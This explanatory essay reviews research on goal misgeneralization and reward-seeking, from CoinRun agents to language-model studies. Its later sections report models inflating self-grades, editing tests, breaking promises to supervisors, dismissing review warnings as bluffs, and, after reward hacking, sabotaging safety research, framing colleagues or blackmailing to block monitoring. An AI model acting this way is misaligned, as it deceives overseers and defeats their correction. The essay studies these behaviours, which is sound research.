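Other games need more variety in training. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so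 whether this was a mistake depends on which one the designer cared about.

An agent can also learn a goal that matches the reward only loosely. In one game, an agent needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for opening the chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

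If the designer can't add rewarded levels of the new kind, a person may be able to choose the right goal. Armstrong and colleagues used ACE, a proprietary algorithm that compares the training levels with unrewarded pictures from 50 new levels and proposes two rewards that fit the training data. A person then looks at a typical picture for each reward and picks the one that shows the intended goal. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that maximised the average of both rewards without a person's choice.

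### Looking inside the CoinRun agent

PPO trains a policy, or *actor*, and a prediction of future reward, or *critic*. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different things. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions for 950 images were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference.

In a further test, the character could pass through the wall at the end. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

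A coin detector in an agent's network is weak evidence that the agent seeks coins. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* had a feature that responded to coins, and coins seemed to raise its predicted return. But when Langosco's team moved the coin, the same agent ran to the end of the level unless it hit the coin on the way.

### Is reward the target?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent does not, in general, aim at reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which the reward affects the advantage Â, and Â determines how the network's weights change. The CoinRun policy receives only pixels as input, so if the designer deleted the reward code after training, the agent would play exactly as before.

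Reward can become the agent's aim only if some computation about reward is already influencing its actions when a reward arrives, so that the update can strengthen that computation. If a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever led the robot to find the rubbish and pick it up. The robot could also get reward by pressing the button itself, but if it has never done so, no reward has ever made that action more likely. Q-learning's guarantee of finding the best policy doesn't apply to this robot, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

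Turner argues that selecting agents for high returns need not produce agents that want high returns, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. The CoinRun results support this argument. But they don't rule out agents that aim at reward, because the agents tested never observed their reward and could influence it only by playing.

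*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a disagreement between Turner and the writer Gwern, who thinks that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. Agents that plan are the clearest examples. AlphaZero looks ahead at possible continuations of a game and prefers moves with a better predicted result, so predicted reward guides every move. DQN also chooses actions by comparing predicted returns. But these agents pursue reward only as they have learned to predict it, so a planner that relied on the CoinRun agent's critic would go to the wall and stay there.

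An agent can also learn to control its reward without having any concept of reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers a language model that answers a question and then grades its own answer, with the grade as its reward. A grade of 1 earns a reward of 1 however bad the answer is, which is 0.3 more than an honest grade of 0.7 would earn. Training therefore favours inflated grades, and these appeared in the paper's experiments. The model can learn to inflate its grades by trial and error, without understanding why this works.

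Unlike CoinRun agents, language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before their reinforcement learning begins. A model may already be reasoning about how to satisfy a grader, and reward can strengthen that habit. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task.

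### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to help users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. They then compared how often the two copies used comprehensions:

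gap = (rate when the grader prefers comprehensions) − (rate when users prefer comprehensions)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preferences, negative if it follows users' preferences, and near zero if neither affects its behaviour. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

Højmark and colleagues first tried this on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

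They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each other party (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) grew in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little.

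In a further test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
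|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had also broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. Its dishonesty almost disappeared when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so the dishonesty was not a fixed habit. In a second test, which involved falsifying reports, the gap was again much larger for the late checkpoint.

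Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so these models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

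This is good evidence that some models represent a grader and adjust their behaviour to suit it, but most of the tasks were short, and the o3 results come from a single training run. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The test doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

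The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during the same stage of training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The trend also appeared in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

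Later training reduced the share of samples with reasoning about grading and oversight from 54.9% to 2.7% in one test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is more sceptical of the published transcripts.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which a hint about the reward conflicts with a direct instruction about whether to give an odd or an even number. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3. It sometimes did so even after being warned that people would review its reasoning, and often seemed to conclude that the warning was a bluff. One commenter thought that only a model close to caring about reward in the current episode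 would behave like this. The reply was that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to show its ultimate goal.

Networks' internal representations also provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for tasks that are easier and harder to exploit, and that the difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than finding a representation alone, because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

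### When reward hacking spreads

Learning to exploit the reward in one task can also change how a model behaves in others. In a 2025 study, Anthropic's models learned to exploit the company's own coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ones. Some, for example, tried to sabotage safety research. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up that study.

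Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints on how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests run. By the end of training, it cheated nearly every time. They then put it in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could frame a colleague for a legal violation and another where it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor the model. Another AI model scored its conduct.

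| Training | Misalignment score in separate runs (higher is worse) |
|---|---|
| Reward for cheating | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| The same, with instructions that cheating is acceptable here | About the same as for models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents that approve of reward hacking, then reward for cheating | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Instructions of this kind are called *inoculation prompting*. The roughly 56,000 documents were meant to have the same effect in advance, and after training on them the model gave answers more favourable to reward hacking. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Part of this difference existed before the reinforcement learning, though only in the monitoring scenario.

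All three versions used the same coding problems and rewarded the same cheating, so the reward alone can't explain the different results. What a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on what it already associates with the rewarded behaviour. This fits Turner's view that reward changes a network without defining its goals. It is less clear how reliable the instructions are as a remedy. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from them in the models they tested.

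Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether teaching a model good principles first would prevent it from learning to cheat. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for exploiting coding tasks. For comparison, they gave the original model the same rewards, and its rate of cheating on a new set of coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on coding problems, but in text tasks unlike those in training, they cheated less than the original model did after the same rewards.

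In a second experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests written as maths problems and refusing the same requests in plain words. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests in maths form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps, but hardly changed for plain requests. Here the training included examples that separated the two cases, like the moved coins in CoinRun. Models with the constitution learned more slowly but reached about the same rate after 120 steps. In 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

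Cheating can also carry over to quite different tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that it spread to unseen domains in small open models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured an increase in exploitation after reasoning training, including on tasks other than coding. In one of their tests, a customer-service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, but can improve its ratings by not sending it to angry customers. Some of the models had trained on more than maths and coding, so that other training may account for part of the increase.

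A model can reason a lot about graders without becoming malicious in general. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of a malicious persona in the o3 checkpoints, which had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during that stage of training. But they ran only some of the tests from Anthropic's study. In another test, which pushed the model hard towards a goal, the late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of samples.
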